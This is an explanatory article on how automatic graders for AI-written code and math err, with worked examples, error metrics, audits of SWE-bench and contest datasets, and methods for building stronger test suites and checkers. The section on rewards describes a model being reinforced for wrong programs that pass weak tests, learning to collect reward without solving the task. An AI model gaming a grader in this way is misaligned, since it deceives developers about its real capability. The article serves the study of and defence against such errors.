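# Strengthened Test Suites and Formal Checkers as Gold References for Code and Math Graders

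## Graders, gold references and the two kinds of error

A grader is a fast automatic check that decides whether a program, answer or proof written by an AI model counts as correct. Developers use graders to score models on benchmarks and to assign rewards during training. Some of a grader's verdicts are wrong. To measure these errors, developers compare its verdicts with those of a gold reference, a slower and more reliable check, on the same work. The reference is usually too slow to replace the grader, because training can require millions of verdicts. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 training steps with 512 sampled responses in each, or about 5.3 million responses to grade.

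### What graders check

The usual grader for code is a test suite, a set of inputs with expected outputs, normally hidden from the model. The grader runs the model's program on each input and accepts the program if every output matches.

Take a small task. The program must return the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers, and the list always has at least two distinct values. The suite has three tests:

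| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| `[1,2,3]` | 2 |
| `[5,1,4]` | 4 |
| `[7,9]` | 7 |

Suppose the model writes the Python expression `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list in ascending order and takes the second item from the end. This program passes all three tests. But on `[3,3,1]` it returns 3, because the sorted list is `[1,3,3]`, and the right answer is 1. A correct program is `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which removes duplicates before sorting. The two programs' results differ only when the largest value occurs more than once, and none of the three test lists repeats a number.

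Real benchmarks have the same kind of gap. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, examined HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks with fewer than ten tests each on average. One task is to return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. The program happened to pass the original tests but failed an added test in which both lists were `[6,8,1]`.

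Math graders mostly check the final answer. DeepSeek's developers had the model put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple program could find it and compare it with the answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describes three steps. The checker extracts the answer, normalizes the notation, and tests for equality by comparing strings, allowing a numeric tolerance or using symbolic algebra. Any of these can go wrong. For example, a checker that compares strings will reject 0.5 if the key contains 1/2, even though the two are equal. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), widely used checkers differ in reliability by 41 percentage points, mostly because of how they treat whitespace.

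A final answer can also be right for a bad reason. Someone who "simplifies" 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, so an answer checker accepts it. This is a grading error only if the developer meant to reward valid reasoning and not just a correct answer. The developer therefore has to define "correct" before anyone can count the grader's errors.

The difference matters in practice. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that models trained on final-answer rewards still often write invalid proofs. A task that asks for a proof may also have no final answer to match, so developers use a second language model as a judge, which reads the proof and returns a verdict. Developers can partly choose how strict the judge is. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), requiring a unanimous vote made an acceptance more trustworthy, while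 a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs.

### Counting the errors

Comparing the grader's verdict with the truth gives four possible cases.

| | Work is correct | Work is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Grader rejects | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The program `sorted(xs)[-2]` is a false positive of the three-test suite. Adding a fourth test with the input `[4,4]` and the expected output `None` produces a false negative. The task guarantees at least two distinct values, so it doesn't specify what a program should do with `[4,4]`. The correct program stops with an error on that input, so the enlarged suite rejects it.

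Three ratios summarize the table:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Precision is the share of accepted work that is correct, and recall is the share of correct work that the grader accepts. The false positive rate is the share of wrong work that the grader accepts. (The false negative rate, FN/(TP+FN), is just one minus recall.)

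As an invented example, suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 600 are correct and 400 wrong, and the grader accepts 570 of the correct ones and 80 of the wrong ones. Precision is then 570/650, or 88%, recall is 570/600, or 95%, and the false positive rate is 80/400, or 20%. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which is 80/650, or 12%. The two have different denominators and can differ widely. If a weaker model gets only 100 of 1,000 programs right, the same grader, with the same recall and false positive rate, accepts 95 correct programs and 180 wrong ones, and precision falls to 35%.

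The false positive rate also depends on which wrong programs are in the sample. The three-test suite has a false positive rate of 100% if every wrong program is `sorted(xs)[-2]`, and zero if every wrong program crashes on all inputs. An error rate therefore applies to a particular combination of grader, tasks and model, and a developer who changes the model should expect to measure it again.

Describing a grader also requires more than one of the ratios. In *LemmaBench* (2026), human experts agreed with a model judge on 67–83% of the proofs it had accepted. This figure estimates the judge's precision but doesn't show how many correct proofs it rejected.

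### When the verdict is a reward

On a benchmark, a false positive inflates a score. In training it also changes the model. The training method in *DeepSeek-R1*, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each one a reward $r_i$, which in the simplest case is 1 for an accepted response and 0 for a rejected one. It then computes an "advantage" for each response:

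$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of eight programs for the second-largest task contains two correct programs, four copies of `sorted(xs)[-2]` and two programs that crash. The three-test suite accepts six of the eight, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every accepted program, right or wrong, gets an advantage of +0.58, and the crashing ones get −1.73. With `[3,3,1]` added to the suite, only the two correct programs pass. Their advantage rises to +1.73, and that of `sorted(xs)[-2]` falls to −0.58. Leaving out this one test therefore makes training reinforce the wrong program instead of discouraging it, and cuts the correct programs' advantage to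 a third.

How much harm this does depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose they strike at random, so that the chance of an error depends only on whether the work is correct. Then the average reward for correct work exceeds the average reward for wrong work by

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

For the invented grader above, J is 1 − 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.75. The signal is a quarter weaker than with a perfect grader but still in the right direction, and the noise averages out over many samples. At J = 0, the verdicts carry no information about correctness.

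Zhang (2026) stresses in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a weak test suite, by contrast, accepts the same wrong program every time the model produces it, so the errors do not average out. The model can benefit from these errors without seeing the tests, because repeated feedback is enough. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore treats false positives as the more dangerous error, since they let a model collect reward without solving the task.

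The evidence on that ranking is less clear. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments on code in which false positives did more harm than false negatives at equal J. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a small model grading code had high recall but lower precision than a larger one, and was a poor source of rewards. However, the comparison could not separate the effects of the two kinds of error. An audit should probably report both error rates.

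### How does a tester know the right output?

All of these formulas assume that somebody knows which work is correct. Software testers call a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of determining what a program should produce for a given input. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates it with a function that checks for leap years. Running the function on 1900 is easy, but judging whether the output "false" is correct requires already knowing that 1900 was not a leap year.

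In the second-largest task, anyone can supply the input `[3,3,1]`, but writing the correct expected output requires noticing the word "distinct". A tester who overlooked it would record 3, and the suite would accept the wrong program and reject the correct one. Extra tests from the same tester would only repeat the mistake. Sion and April (2026) make this point in *Who Verifies the Builder?* about coding agents that write both a program and its tests. If the agent misreads the specification, the program and the tests can agree with each other and both be wrong.

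Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. They call a real oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A sound grader therefore has no false positives, and a complete one has no false negatives.

Even a tester with perfect expected outputs faces a second limit. In *Structured programming*, a working document of August 1969, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His *Notes on Structured Programming* gives the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years, so any feasible test covers a negligible fraction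 of them.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains an exception. If the set of inputs is finite and small, a tester can try every one. There are 100,000 lists of exactly five digits from 0 to 9, and a computer can test them all quickly. If the lists can be any length, the number of cases is infinite and a suite can only sample them.

A proof can cover every possible input. People or AI models write a statement and its proof in a formal language, and software called a proof assistant checks the proof. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small program called the kernel does the checking. For the running example, the statement would be that, for every list with at least two distinct values, the program returns a member of the list that is smaller than exactly one other distinct value in it. A Lean version of `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` satisfies this, and one proof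 establishes it for lists of every length, including the odd cases nobody thought to test, as Kleppmann noted in *Prediction* (2025). No such proof can exist for `sorted(xs)[-2]`, because `[3,3,1]` is a counterexample. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) describes testing as giving confidence and proof as giving a guarantee, though the guarantee covers only the statement as written.

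### What "gold" means

The easiest gold reference to build is a strengthened test suite. Liu and colleagues expanded HumanEval from fewer than ten tests per task to an average of 764. That is too many expected outputs to work out by hand, so they come from a reference solution, a program that the builders trust to be correct. Differential testing runs the reference solution and the model's program on the same inputs and compares their outputs. If a task has a precise specification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it can replace tests. For mathematics, a proof assistant can check an answer or a proof after someone has translated it into the assistant's formal language, a step called formalization.

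A "gold" reference is better than the grader but not perfect. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles as heuristic devices that are useful for making decisions but sometimes misleading, and this is true of every kind of reference. Liu and colleagues found errors in HumanEval's own reference solutions. A flawless proof of a badly translated statement proves something other than the intended claim. Zhang inspected 2,821 passes that a weak suite had rewarded and a much larger suite had rejected, and confirmed real bugs in just under half of them.

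Errors in the reference cause errors in the grader's measured performance. In the invented example, the 80 false positives are programs that the grader accepted and the reference rejected. If half of them are actually correct, and the reference is right about everything else, the grader's precision is 94% instead of 88%, and its false positive rate is 11% instead of 20%. Somebody therefore has to examine a sample of the disagreements closely and decide whether the grader or the reference is right, a step called adjudication.

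## How often weak test suites accept wrong programs

Published estimates of how often test suites accept wrong programs range from about 2% to more than 60%. Much of this spread comes from studies using different denominators. Some researchers report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is one minus the precision defined above. Others report the share of tasks with a weak suite, or the share of leaderboard entries whose rank changes after a correction. The first measure is the most informative about a grader, so the comparisons below convert other figures to it where the data allow.

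### Program repair and programming contests

The problem is older than language models. Automated program repair systems modify a buggy program until it passes its test suite. In 2015, Zichao Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches from three such systems and found that most of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. Many simply deleted functionality. In the same year, Edward Smith and colleagues gave each buggy program two independent test suites, one to guide the repair and one held back. Patches that passed the first suite often failed tests in the second, which in effect served as a gold reference.

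*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports the same problem for language models. DeepMind, which built AlphaCode to solve programming contest problems, inspected samples of programs that had passed the tests. In existing datasets, 30% or more of the passing programs were wrong. In DeepMind's own dataset, CodeContests, the figure was 62% with tests collected from contest websites. It fell to 4% after DeepMind generated more tests by mutating existing inputs and dropped evaluation problems that still had too few. The paper calls these numbers "false positive rates", but they are percentages of passing programs, not of wrong programs.

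The 4% also leaves out programs that compute the right answer too slowly. Contest problems limit time and memory, so these programs would be rejected, but the paper counts them separately as "slow positives". *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of passing programs are wrong for APPS, an older dataset. For CodeContests, it cites a figure of 46% for passing programs that would fail the contests' own tests, mostly for being too slow. A developer who trains on the expanded CodeContests tests would therefore seldom reward a wrong answer but would often reward an inefficient algorithm.

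### Patches for real repositories

SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 GitHub issues from 12 Python projects, raised the same question for larger programs. An AI agent reads an issue's description and edits the project's code. The grader then runs tests from the pull request (the proposed code change) in which the developers fixed the issue. Their fix is called the gold patch. Many studies use a subset, either Lite, with 300 tasks, or Verified, with 500 tasks that professional developers screened.

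Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, compared 251 passing patches from one agent with the gold patches by hand. They classed 32 as incorrect, 37 as incomplete and 9 as changing different files or functions from the gold patch. These 78 patches are 31% of the passes. The paper's best-known result, a fall in the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, also reflects the removal of 82 patches for issues whose text or comments gave away the solution, although a copied solution can be correct. Removing only the 78 patches would reduce the agent's solved tasks from 251 to 173, or from 10.9% of the benchmark to 7.5%.

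People also make mistakes when they compare patches by hand. In one of the paper's examples of an incorrect fix, the gold patch reverses a Python dictionary and the agent's patch reverses only the dictionary's keys. But reversing a dictionary in Python yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, should behave identically.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write extra tests for each task. The researchers ran these tests on the gold patch and on patches that had passed the original suite. Instead of reading every patch, two researchers examined the cases where the results differed. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, asks for a curve-fitting function that handles missing data in its inputs `x` and `y`. The original test has missing values in both. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each input separately, so when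 only `x` had missing values, the lists ended up with unequal lengths and the function raised an error.

Yu and colleagues found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as passes, 176 on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. The new tests exposed 262 of them. The researchers found the other 83 by fixing SWE-bench's log parser, which extracts test results from the output and had misread some tests whose log entries ran over several lines.

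The same 345 patches yield very different percentages:

- **Leaderboard entries.** The corrections changed the rank of 18 of 44 entries on Lite (40.9%) and 11 of 45 on Verified (24.4%). A few patches can do this. Amazon's agent led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%.
- **Tasks.** The new tests showed that 23 of the 300 Lite tasks (7.7%) and 26 of the 500 Verified tasks (5.2%) had insufficient suites.
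- **Passing patches on those tasks.** The new tests rejected 170 of 599 on Lite (28%) and 92 of 584 on Verified (16%).
- **All passing patches.** The leaderboard scores add up to roughly 3,450 passing patches on Lite and 7,500 on Verified, so the wrong ones are about 5% and 2%.

The last pair is the one to compare with the 31% from Aleithan and colleagues. It is probably an underestimate, because the new tests can miss faults too.

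### Tests written for each attempt

A more recent audit, *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found many more errors. It examined 4,487 passing trials (single attempts at a task) by Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks. For each trial, a language-model agent splits the task description into separate requirements, looks for any that the trial may violate, and writes a test for each suspected fault. The test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the trial. A second agent then checks whether the task description requires the behaviour being tested. The audit counts a trial as refuted if at least one test meets both conditions.

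| Benchmark | Passing trials | Refuted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

The total mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 63% of the passing trials and 80% of the refuted ones. Its 2,848 passes come from only 113 tasks, so one gap in a test suite can account for many refutations. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from two tasks.

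The 1,545 refuted trials are 34% of the passes and 17% of all 8,862 trials, so counting them as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. If every trial the benchmarks rejected was really wrong, the refuted trials are also 26% of the 5,920 wrong trials. Only this 26% is a false positive rate in the sense defined earlier.

Each refutation comes with a test that anyone can rerun, which is better evidence than a model's opinion. But the test depends on a language model's interpretation of what the task requires, and task descriptions are often vague. One DeepSWE task introduces a flag that shows whether a text display is following the newest entries, but does not define its value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets it to false in that case, and all 30 audited trials set it to true. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the description and do not count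 such trials as refuted, because they excuse a failure if the description never states the requirement and most of the models miss it.

The results depend on how the audit is done. A simpler version reuses each new test on every trial of the same task, without judging each failure separately. It rejected 1,863 trials on three of the benchmarks, but the full audit upheld only about half of those rejections. SWE-ABS, which strengthens test suites before any attempt is examined, rejected 248 trials on the same benchmarks.

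The problem again looks milder when tasks are counted instead of passing trials. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. In 9.4% of the tasks, low-coverage tests were the problem human reviewers chose most often, and an agent-based review chose the same problem in 4.1%. Yao and colleagues refuted 29.2% of the passing trials on the same benchmark. The two results may be compatible, because OpenAI reviewed in depth only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, and a task whose main fault was something else could still have weak tests.

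### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review that used human judgment instead of extra tests. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, about 265 of which had passed the benchmark's grader, and 47 of the original human patches. The maintainers did not know which submissions came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which the projects had originally merged.

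METR used that 68% to adjust for noise in the maintainers' decisions. For example, if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing AI patches. Without it, they turned down between half and two-thirds.

"Would not be merged" covers more than "wrong". Maintainers could reject a patch because it failed to fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality, for instance if it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A patch rejected only for quality may work perfectly. Maintainers also did not have their normal automatic checks, and the agents could not revise their work after feedback, whereas human contributors usually do. The share of passing patches that are functionally wrong is therefore probably well below half.

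Four studies have estimated the share of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified that fail a stricter check: about 2% (Yu and colleagues), 7.6% (Yao and colleagues), 22% (Aleithan and colleagues, 25 of 112 passes) and roughly half (METR). The studies judged different patches by different standards, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the gap between estimates. For functional errors alone, a few percent to perhaps 10% seems the most plausible range for recent agents. Both estimates based on executable evidence fall in that range, though both studies could have missed faults.

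### Why the suites are weak

As OpenAI notes, developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change. The tests were never meant to grade other people's solutions. Developers know what their own patch does, so they have little reason to test for mistakes it does not make.

In a SWE-Bench Pro task that Yao and colleagues examined, the official test checks only one of six required behaviours, that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`. The task is to change Navidrome, a music server, so that it records the image files belonging to each album. This includes adding a database column for the file paths and triggering a full rescan of the music library. A patch by GPT-5.6-sol passed the test because it finds the file, but it never creates the column, so it has nowhere to store the path. The project's existing database tests fail on this patch with the message "no such column", but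 the benchmark does not run them.

Contest suites are weak in a different way, because their inputs are few and short. The contest site Codeforces shows only part of any test longer than about 400 characters, so a dataset collected from the site lacks many of the large inputs that expose slow programs. Even large inputs may not be enough. He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so the program finishes quickly even on big ones. To make it time out, a tester has to think of using a tree that is one long chain.

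Other contest errors appear only for particular combinations of values. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem in which the player repeatedly removes two neighbouring numbers from a list and scores the difference between them. Two programs had passed the benchmark's tests, but on the new input `[98,77,2,86,25,79,96]` one returned a maximum score of 159 and the other 167. The correct maximum is 159, reached by removing 98 and 77 for 21 points, 86 and 25 for 61, and then 2 and 79, which have become neighbours, for 77. The second program had ignored part of the rule that the numbers must be neighbours when they are removed.

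Benchmark builders rarely catch such gaps because their usual check before admitting a task is to confirm that the reference solution passes. This detects a suite that rejects the reference solution but not one that also accepts wrong programs. The three-test suite for the second-largest task would pass this check, since `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` returns the expected 2, 4 and 7. Human screening may miss the problem too. The 93 developers who screened SWE-bench for the Verified subset looked for tests that would reject valid solutions, and Yu and colleagues still found 26 tasks with insufficient tests among the 500 that remained.

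Writing tests specially for a benchmark has not solved this problem. DeepSWE uses tests written by hand to accept any correct implementation, yet its refutation rate is higher than that of either SWE-bench variant in the audit. One likely reason is that its tasks are longer and contain more requirements, so both the agent and the test writer can overlook more.

### The same suite with different programs

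He and colleagues measured how much the share of wrong programs among those that pass a test suite varies with the model that wrote the programs. They had three language models write programs for 1,253 contest problems, ran the programs on tests made by the CodeContests method, and compared the results with verdicts from the contest site or its official tests. The table gives the share of passing programs that were wrong or too slow, by problem difficulty. The average weights the four difficulty levels equally.

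| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4+ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7% | 36% | 61% | 89% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 10% | 23% | 44% | 76% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 5% | 13% | 42% | 15% |

Part of this pattern probably arises because weaker models and harder problems yield fewer correct programs, which lowers precision, as in the earlier invented example. Small tests are also bad at catching slow programs, and He and colleagues found that 30.0% of the models' incorrect programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 14.9% of incorrect human ones.

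*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* notes that drawing fewer samples per problem tends to lower the false positive rate. A model that submits thousands of programs for a problem it cannot solve has thousands of chances to pass by luck. A rate from a benchmark with one attempt per task may be too low for a training run that samples hundreds.

### The rates side by side

The percentages in the first seven rows of this table are shares of passing programs. Those in the last three rows are shares of tasks or leaderboard entries, so they are not comparable with the others.

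| Source and suite | Rate | Denominator | Evidence of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, CodeContests | 62% with original tests, 4% with added tests | Passing programs | Inspection of a sample; slow programs not counted |
| He and colleagues, CodeContests tests | 15–48% | Passing programs from each of three models | Official tests or verdicts; slow programs counted |
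| Aleithan and colleagues, SWE-bench | 31% | 251 passing patches from one agent | Comparison with the gold patch by hand |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite and Verified | 5% and 2% | About 3,450 and 7,500 passing patches | New tests with human review, and a corrected log parser |
| Yao and colleagues, five benchmarks | 34% | 4,487 passing trials | A new test that the reference passes and the trial fails, with review by a second model |
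| Yao and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified only | 7.6% | 805 passing trials | Same |
| METR, SWE-bench Verified | About half, after adjustment | About 265 passing patches from five models | Maintainers' refusal to merge, including for code quality |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite and Verified | 7.7% and 5.2% | 300 and 500 tasks | At least one passing patch that new tests showed to be wrong |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 9.4% (humans), 4.1% (agents) | 731 tasks | Reviewers' choice of low-coverage tests as the main fault |
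| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Lite and Verified | 40.9% and 24.4% | 44 and 45 leaderboard entries | Change of rank after correction |

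## Generating test inputs that expose wrong programs

The weak suites described above mostly lack the right inputs, so the builder of a stronger suite starts by adding them. A useful input is legal, meaning the task description allows it, and makes at least one plausible wrong program fail.

Failing a test on an illegal input doesn't show that a program is wrong. In the second-largest task, `[4,4]` is illegal because it has no second distinct value. A suite that includes it and expects `None` rejects the correct program. It also rejects the wrong program `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which returns 4, so the suite appears to have caught that program's mistake without having tested for it. The legal input `[4,4,1]` does test for it, because the right answer is 1 and the wrong program returns 4.

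### How EvalPlus adds inputs

Liu and colleagues strengthened HumanEval with a procedure they call EvalPlus. For each task, they first gave ChatGPT the reference solution, some existing test inputs and an instruction to produce interesting new ones, and collected about 30 "seed" inputs. A language model is useful here because it can satisfy conditions that random generation rarely meets, such as that a string must be a palindrome.

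Asking a language model for thousands of inputs would be slow and expensive, so an ordinary program generates the rest. It picks an input from the pool, makes a small change that suits the input's data type, and adds the result to the pool, where it can be picked and changed again.

| Type of data | Possible changes |
|---|---|
| Number | Add or subtract 1 |
| Text | Remove, repeat or alter a piece |
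| List | Remove or repeat an item; insert or substitute an altered item |
| Dictionary | Remove an entry, alter a value, or add an altered entry |

In the second-largest task, repeating the 5 in `[5,1,4]` gives `[5,1,4,5]`. The wrong program returns 5 on this list instead of 4, so one small change to an existing test exposes it.

The same changes can produce illegal inputs. Subtracting 1 from the second number in `[4,5]` gives `[4,4]`. EvalPlus therefore filters inputs with preconditions, assertions that every legal input must satisfy. For this task the precondition would be `assert len(set(xs)) >= 2`. Liu and colleagues wrote preconditions by hand for 83 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs for the inputs that pass.

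With a limit of one hour per task for generating inputs, this produced HumanEval+, which has 80 times as many tests as HumanEval. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. GPT-4 wrote one program per task, so 20 of its 145 passing programs failed the new tests. If the new tests are correct, 14% of the GPT-4 programs that passed HumanEval were wrong. The largest relative drop among 26 models was between 19% and 29%, depending on how many attempts each model had. One open model, WizardCoder-CodeLlama, tied with ChatGPT on the original tests but beat it on the new ones, though only by two tasks.

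These results are from 2023, and the models are long out of date. The EvalPlus developers later applied the method to MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with three tests each. The new version, MBPP+, has about 35 times as many tests. An auditor should run the old tests along with the new ones, because the new set may not include them. Zhang found no overlap between the two sets on 313 of 378 MBPP tasks.

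### Reducing a large suite

Running 764 tests on every program takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues also built a small version of the test suite. They listed what each test achieves, such as which wrong programs it rejects, and then repeatedly chose the test that added the most to those already chosen. This is a standard approximate method for the "set cover" problem. They tried three definitions of what a test achieves, with the following results for GPT-4.

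| What the reduced suite preserves | Tests per task | GPT-4's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| (Original HumanEval) | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Branches of the reference solution that the tests execute | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Mutants that the tests reject | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Other models' wrong programs that the tests reject | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| All three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| (Full HumanEval+) | 764.1 | 76.2% |

The full suite lowers GPT-4's score by 12.2 points, and sixteen tests account for 10.4 of them. Tests chosen only to preserve branch coverage account for 2.4. A test can execute a faulty line without triggering the fault, and a one-line program like `sorted(xs)[-2]` has no branches, so any test covers it completely.

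Liu and colleagues chose the tests for GPT-4's row without using GPT-4's programs, so the reduced suite works on a model that was not used to build it. But it only preserves the full suite's ability to detect mistakes that an earlier program or mutant made, and a new model may make others. It seems sensible to use the reduced suite as the grader and keep the full one as the gold reference.

### Generators and validators for contest problems

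Mutation, which makes small random changes to existing inputs, works badly for contest problems because their inputs often have a complicated structure. Suppose a problem gives a list of jobs, some of which must come before others, and asks for a possible order. Adding one random dependency can create a cycle, which leaves no possible order. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked the 1.18 million tests that CodeContests had generated by mutation and found that only 67.1% were legal.

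CodeContests+ replaces these tests with the output of programs that a language model writes for each problem. A generator produces an input from settings such as size and shape. The model also writes about 20 commands that run the generator with different settings, from small cases to the largest allowed. A validator checks each input against the problem statement and reports any violated constraint so the model can correct the generator. A checker then decides whether a program's output is acceptable. About a quarter of the problems on Codeforces have more than one right answer, so comparing outputs as text would reject correct programs.

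HardTests (He et al.), a dataset of 26,600 contest problems, uses a similar design, and its prompts contain useful advice for writing these programs. The validator should check everything the problem statement "guarantees", unless the check would take too long. The generator should build legal inputs directly, because a program that draws random inputs until one is legal may never finish. For the second-largest task, it could pick two different numbers first, then add any others and shuffle the list.

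Validators have bugs too. Wang and colleagues run each validator on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which it must accept. This finds some validators that are too strict but none that have missed a constraint. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) test for both faults. A language model writes an unusual legal input and an illegal one, then rewrites the validator if it rejects the first or accepts the second. They report finding both faults in CodeContests+, where one validator rejected a legal value of zero and another accepted up to about 2 million pairs of friends in a problem that allows 100,000, so a correct program could run out of time. Human experts had to write or repair the validator or checker for fewer than 5% of problems, mostly hard ones.

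A proof can replace this checking. In *VeriContest* (2026), a language model writes each generator along with a proof that every input it produces satisfies the program's formal precondition, and a verification tool checks the proof. The inputs are then legal as long as the precondition matches the problem statement.

To measure the effect of their changes, Wang and colleagues ran 1.72 million contest submissions with known verdicts. For more than 4,000 of about 10,000 problems, the original CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions because of illegal inputs and missing checkers. These tests also rejected at least 90% of the wrong submissions, so a builder who checked only that would have thought them excellent. CodeContests+ nearly doubled the number of problems whose tests did well at both accepting correct submissions and rejecting wrong ones.

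*AutoCode* (2025) also combines a generator, a validator and a checker, and reports more than 98% agreement with official verdicts. Agreement is less informative than separate false positive and false negative rates because it combines both kinds of error.

### Inputs for programs that are too slow

HardTests (He et al.) is designed partly to catch programs that compute the right answer too slowly. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote ten small inputs directly and a generator for larger random ones. When the possible answers fell into categories, such as "yes" and "no", GPT-4o wrote a separate generator for each category. Without these separate generators, almost every random input might have the answer "no", and a program that always prints "no" would pass.

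GPT-4o also described flawed programs that a contestant might write, such as a brute-force search, and then wrote generators for inputs that would make them fail. As with the tree problem in the previous section, a large input does not always expose a slow program. One problem gives the heights of up to 100,000 squares in a row. A player starts on any square and moves right as long as the next square is no higher, and the program must find the greatest possible number of moves. A good program scans the row once, while a slow one simulates a separate walk from every square. On random heights, each walk ends after a step or two, so the slow program finishes quickly even with 100,000 squares. If every square is lower than the one before, the slow program needs about 5 billion steps and times out.

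For programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the small HardTests inputs alone gave a precision of 42%. Adding the random and category-based inputs raised it to 65%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed programs raised it to 79%. Recall stayed at about 92%. Tests made by the CodeContests method had a precision of 52% and a recall of 86% on the same problems. Even so, on the hardest problems, 44% of the programs that passed the full HardTests suite were wrong or too slow.

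The advantage was smaller for programs written by people. On these programs, HardTests had a precision of 79% and a recall of 93%. TACO, an older dataset whose inputs came directly from a language model, had a precision of 81% and a recall of 81%.

### Inputs aimed at one program

CodeHacker takes real contest submissions that pass an existing test suite but failed the contest's official tests, and tries to find an input that makes each one fail. A language model reads the program, predicts where it might fail, runs it on small inputs to test the prediction, and writes a generator for an input that should trigger the fault. The attempt succeeds only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it correctly, and the target program fails on it.

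Some of these inputs would almost never arise by chance. For example, some programs compare pieces of text by their hashes, which are numbers computed from the text. CodeHacker includes a component that calculates pairs of different texts with the same hash. Only about 0.4% of submissions triggered this component, but it broke all of those.

Finding inputs that expose wrong programs is hard even for a capable model. DeepSeek V3.2 found them for 65% of the target programs with its reasoning mode on and 24% with it off. Ma and colleagues trained a model specifically to write inputs on which two programs give different outputs. As training went on, more of its inputs produced different outputs and fewer were invalid.

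Shi and colleagues added CodeHacker's inputs to CodeContests+ and compared five suites on 2,000 problems. They removed illegal inputs from every suite before computing the last two columns. In those columns, the first figure is for ordinary problems and the second for problems that need a custom checker.

| Suite | Legal inputs | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
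| CodeContests | 71% | 76% / 78% | 99% / 85% |
| TACO | 82% | 84% / 85% | 96% / 83% |
| HardTests | 97% | 79% / 75% | 98% / 87% |
| CodeContests+ | 99.7% | 86% / 84% | 96% / 97% |
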